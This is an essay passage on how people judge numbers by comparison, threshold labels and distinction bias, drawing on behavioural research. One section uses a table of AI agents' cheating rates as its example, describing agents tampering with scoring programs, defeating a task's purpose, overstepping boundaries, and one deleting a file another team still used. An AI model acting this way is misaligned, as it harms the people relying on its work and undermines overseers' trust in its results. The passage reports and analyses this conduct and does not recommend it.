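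A computer could apply the trade-off for them. Hibbard and Peters describe decision tools in which people state how much each attribute matters, and the tool uses their answers to weigh the options. Its recommendation can be wrong if the answers are. Suppose the manager who has to move customer records says that lowering the chance of data loss by 1 in 10,000 is worth two hours of staff time. Plan B lowers the chance from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 40,000, a reduction of 4.75 in 10,000, which is worth 9.5 hours to her. Plan B takes 10 extra hours, so the tool recommends Plan A. If she had said three hours, it would have recommended Plan B. Her company's possible loss of $10 million implies a figure of ten hours, which hardly anyone would guess. She has to be able to judge a small risk before she can say what it is worth, and she would probably need comparison scenarios to do so, like those that help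 people judge the risk from a chemical plant.

### How bad is a cheating rate of 4.1 percent?

In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Gray Swan tested each agent in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

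A company that knows only that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs is in much the same position as Hsee's students who read that a CD changer had a distortion of 0.01 percent. The company knows that lower is better, but not whether 4.1 percent is low. The results for other models help it judge.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
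| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A rate of 4.1 percent is near the better end of the range, at about a twelfth of Grok 4.7's rate and five times the best model's. A salesperson for Claude would rather compare it with Grok's rate, and a salesperson for GPT-6.2 Astra would rather compare it with Astra's. Either comparison is less likely to mislead someone who sees the whole range.

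Even so, a buyer can see from the range which agents cheat less than others, but she still has to decide whether any of them is good enough for her. Converting the rates into numbers of tasks might help. If she gives an agent 200 tasks a week, it would cheat on about eight of them at a rate of 4.1 percent, and on one or two at 0.8 percent. But her tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one kind of task. An agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, and so would an agent that cheated once in every 25 runs of each scenario. The first would be quite safe for a buyer who never gives it that kind of task.

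The rate also leaves out how serious each instance is. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent freeing up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Other cheating might waste a few minutes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives a sense of how much the harm can vary by collecting 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model graded 41 percent of the incidents as negligible, 38 percent as minor, 17 percent as significant and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody verified the reports, most of them concern misbehavior other than cheating, and people probably post about the worse cases more often.

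An agent that cheats less often than another could still cause severe harm more often. Suppose one agent cheats in 4.1 percent of runs and half of those runs cause severe harm, while another cheats in 50.9 percent of runs and 3.4 percent of those cause severe harm. The first causes severe harm in about 2.1 percent of all its runs and the second in about 1.7 percent. Nothing suggests that real agents differ this much in severity, but a buyer can't rule it out from the cheating rates alone.

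Finally, the rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, and Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Adding such intervals to the table would be more honest, but according to Hibbard and Peters it would also make the table less influential. They review research suggesting that people find a precise score, such as 8, easier to judge than a range from 7 to 9, and so give the range less weight. A designer who wants people to use a safety figure therefore has a reason to leave out its confidence interval.

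### Who sets the threshold

Labels raise a similar problem. A scorecard from the hospital experiment, which The King's Fund (2010) published, shows how patients rated their involvement in decisions about their care. One hospital scored 7.2 out of 10 and another 8.9, and both were labelled "good". A third scored 9.1 and was labelled "excellent". A patient who goes by the labels will see a difference between 8.9 and 9.1, but none between 7.2 and 8.9. A careful reader could notice this only because the scorecard also printed the scores.

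Whoever sets the threshold therefore has some control over what people choose. If every hospital counts as at least "good", patients will probably decide by distance. If the threshold falls in the middle of the range, quality will matter more. IESE Insight suggests telling patients that all the hospitals are adequate, because people find it stressful to choose when they think a mistake could kill them. This is kind, and true if the hospitals are adequate, but it lets patients ignore quality, which the scorecard was supposed to help them consider.

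The label "cheated" also depends on a threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses an AI monitor to find such cases and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. Rates of 4 percent from the institute and from Gray Swan would look comparable in a table but would not necessarily describe equally honest agents.

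### Differences that stop mattering

Comparing options can make a difference between them seem more important than it will feel to someone who experiences only one. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked people to imagine that they had written a book of poems and sold 0, 80, 160 or 240 copies. People who considered all four outcomes expected to be noticeably happier with each increase. Among people who imagined only one outcome, those with no sales were much less happy than the rest, but those who sold 80 copies were about as happy as those who sold 240. An author would experience only one of these outcomes, so the people who compared them overestimated how much selling 240 copies instead of 80 would matter to her.

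In another experiment, people who compared lists of unpleasant words predicted that reading 25 would feel considerably worse than reading 10. Length mattered much less to people who actually read one of the lists. The two groups agreed fairly well on how different reading unpleasant words feels from reading pleasant ones. The bias seems to affect differences of degree, such as more words or more sales, and not differences of kind.

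Hsee and Zhang also found that the bias can lead to bad choices. They offered people a larger piece of chocolate for recalling a failure or a smaller piece for recalling a success. Most chose the larger piece, but among people who did only one of the tasks, those who recalled a success and ate the smaller piece were happier.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the experiments on poems and words and again found that people overpredicted how much differences of degree would affect their feelings. The researchers did not repeat the chocolate experiment, so the evidence that people mispredict their feelings is stronger than the evidence that they choose badly as a result.

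People may be especially prone to this mistake when the difference is a number. The behavioral scientist Katy Milkman, in Knowledge at Wharton, warns against fixating on numbers when options score almost the same, such as two five-star restaurants or two interns with similar grades. People can easily do this when they read a table of hospitals or AI agents. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 percent and GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1 percent could easily matter less than the price, even though it looks like a reason to prefer Astra.

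Distinction bias is a weaker objection when the attribute is a risk, for the same reason it is weak when a donor compares charities. The manager who moves customer records will never feel the difference between her two risks, but the customers whose records disappear are still worse off.

### Giving up too much for safety

Techniques that help people take a risk seriously can also make them exaggerate it. Hibbard and Peters cite a study in which people judged how likely they were to take a hypothetical vaccine. Those who saw pictures that made a rare severe reaction more vivid were less willing to take it, although the reaction was no more likely.

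Professionals are also susceptible. Peters describes an experiment by Slovic and others in which forensic clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Some read that similar patients had a 20 percent probability of committing violence in the first months after discharge. Others read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit violence in that period. In the first group, 21 percent would have kept the patient in the hospital, compared with 41 percent in the second. In another version, people described what came to mind. Those who had read a percentage tended to think few such patients were violent, while those who had read "1 out of 10" imagined an attack.

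Clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether to keep all 100 patients, which would prevent violence by 20 people but detain 80 who would have harmed nobody. Still, nearly twice as many chose to keep them because of a change in wording. In another experiment, the vivid wording produced a clear error. Hibbard and Peters report that people rated a disease that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 percent of the population, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

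A warning threshold can lead people to spend a lot of money for a small gain in safety. Suppose a company puts a red warning on any plan with more than a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would cost $100 million. One plan has a chance of 1.1 in a million and gets the warning. Another has a chance of 0.9 in a million and doesn't, but it costs $300,000 more. A manager who never approves a plan with a red warning would spend the extra $300,000 to reduce the expected loss by $20, and she could easily justify her choice by pointing to the warning.

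### Should people compare options or judge them one at a time?

Some researchers favor comparing options. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) had people act as employers and choose candidates for a task. People who compared candidates relied more on past performance and less on gender stereotypes than people who judged one candidate at a time. Past performance was the better guide, so comparing candidates was fairer and more profitable. The case for comparison is strongest when, as here, somebody can check afterward which choice was better.

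Hsee and Zhang's results support the opposite advice for things people will experience one at a time, such as a book's sales or a pair of loudspeakers. A loudspeaker buyer could listen to one pair on Monday and the other on Thursday, and ask herself each time how much she enjoyed the music.

Sunstein argues that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable, and that the right one depends on what the decision is for. A seller can exploit the weaknesses of both. She can show a dictionary with few entries but a handsome cover on its own, and she can let customers listen to her loudspeakers side by side with a rival's if hers sound very slightly better.

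One could object that this leaves people without a rule, since they often disagree about what a decision is for. For example, people ranked the cancer among the elderly above the damage to coral reefs only when they saw both problems, and there is no later experience or measure of performance to show whether they were right. Sunstein suggests that the ideal is "global" evaluation, in which people consider all the relevant options and know everything relevant about them, but accepts that this is often not feasible. Adding a second option brings people only a little closer to that ideal, and sometimes takes them further from it. Someone who sees the cancer and the reefs together can compare a human disease with an ecological problem, but she still doesn't know how either compares with malaria, or what it would cost to address them.
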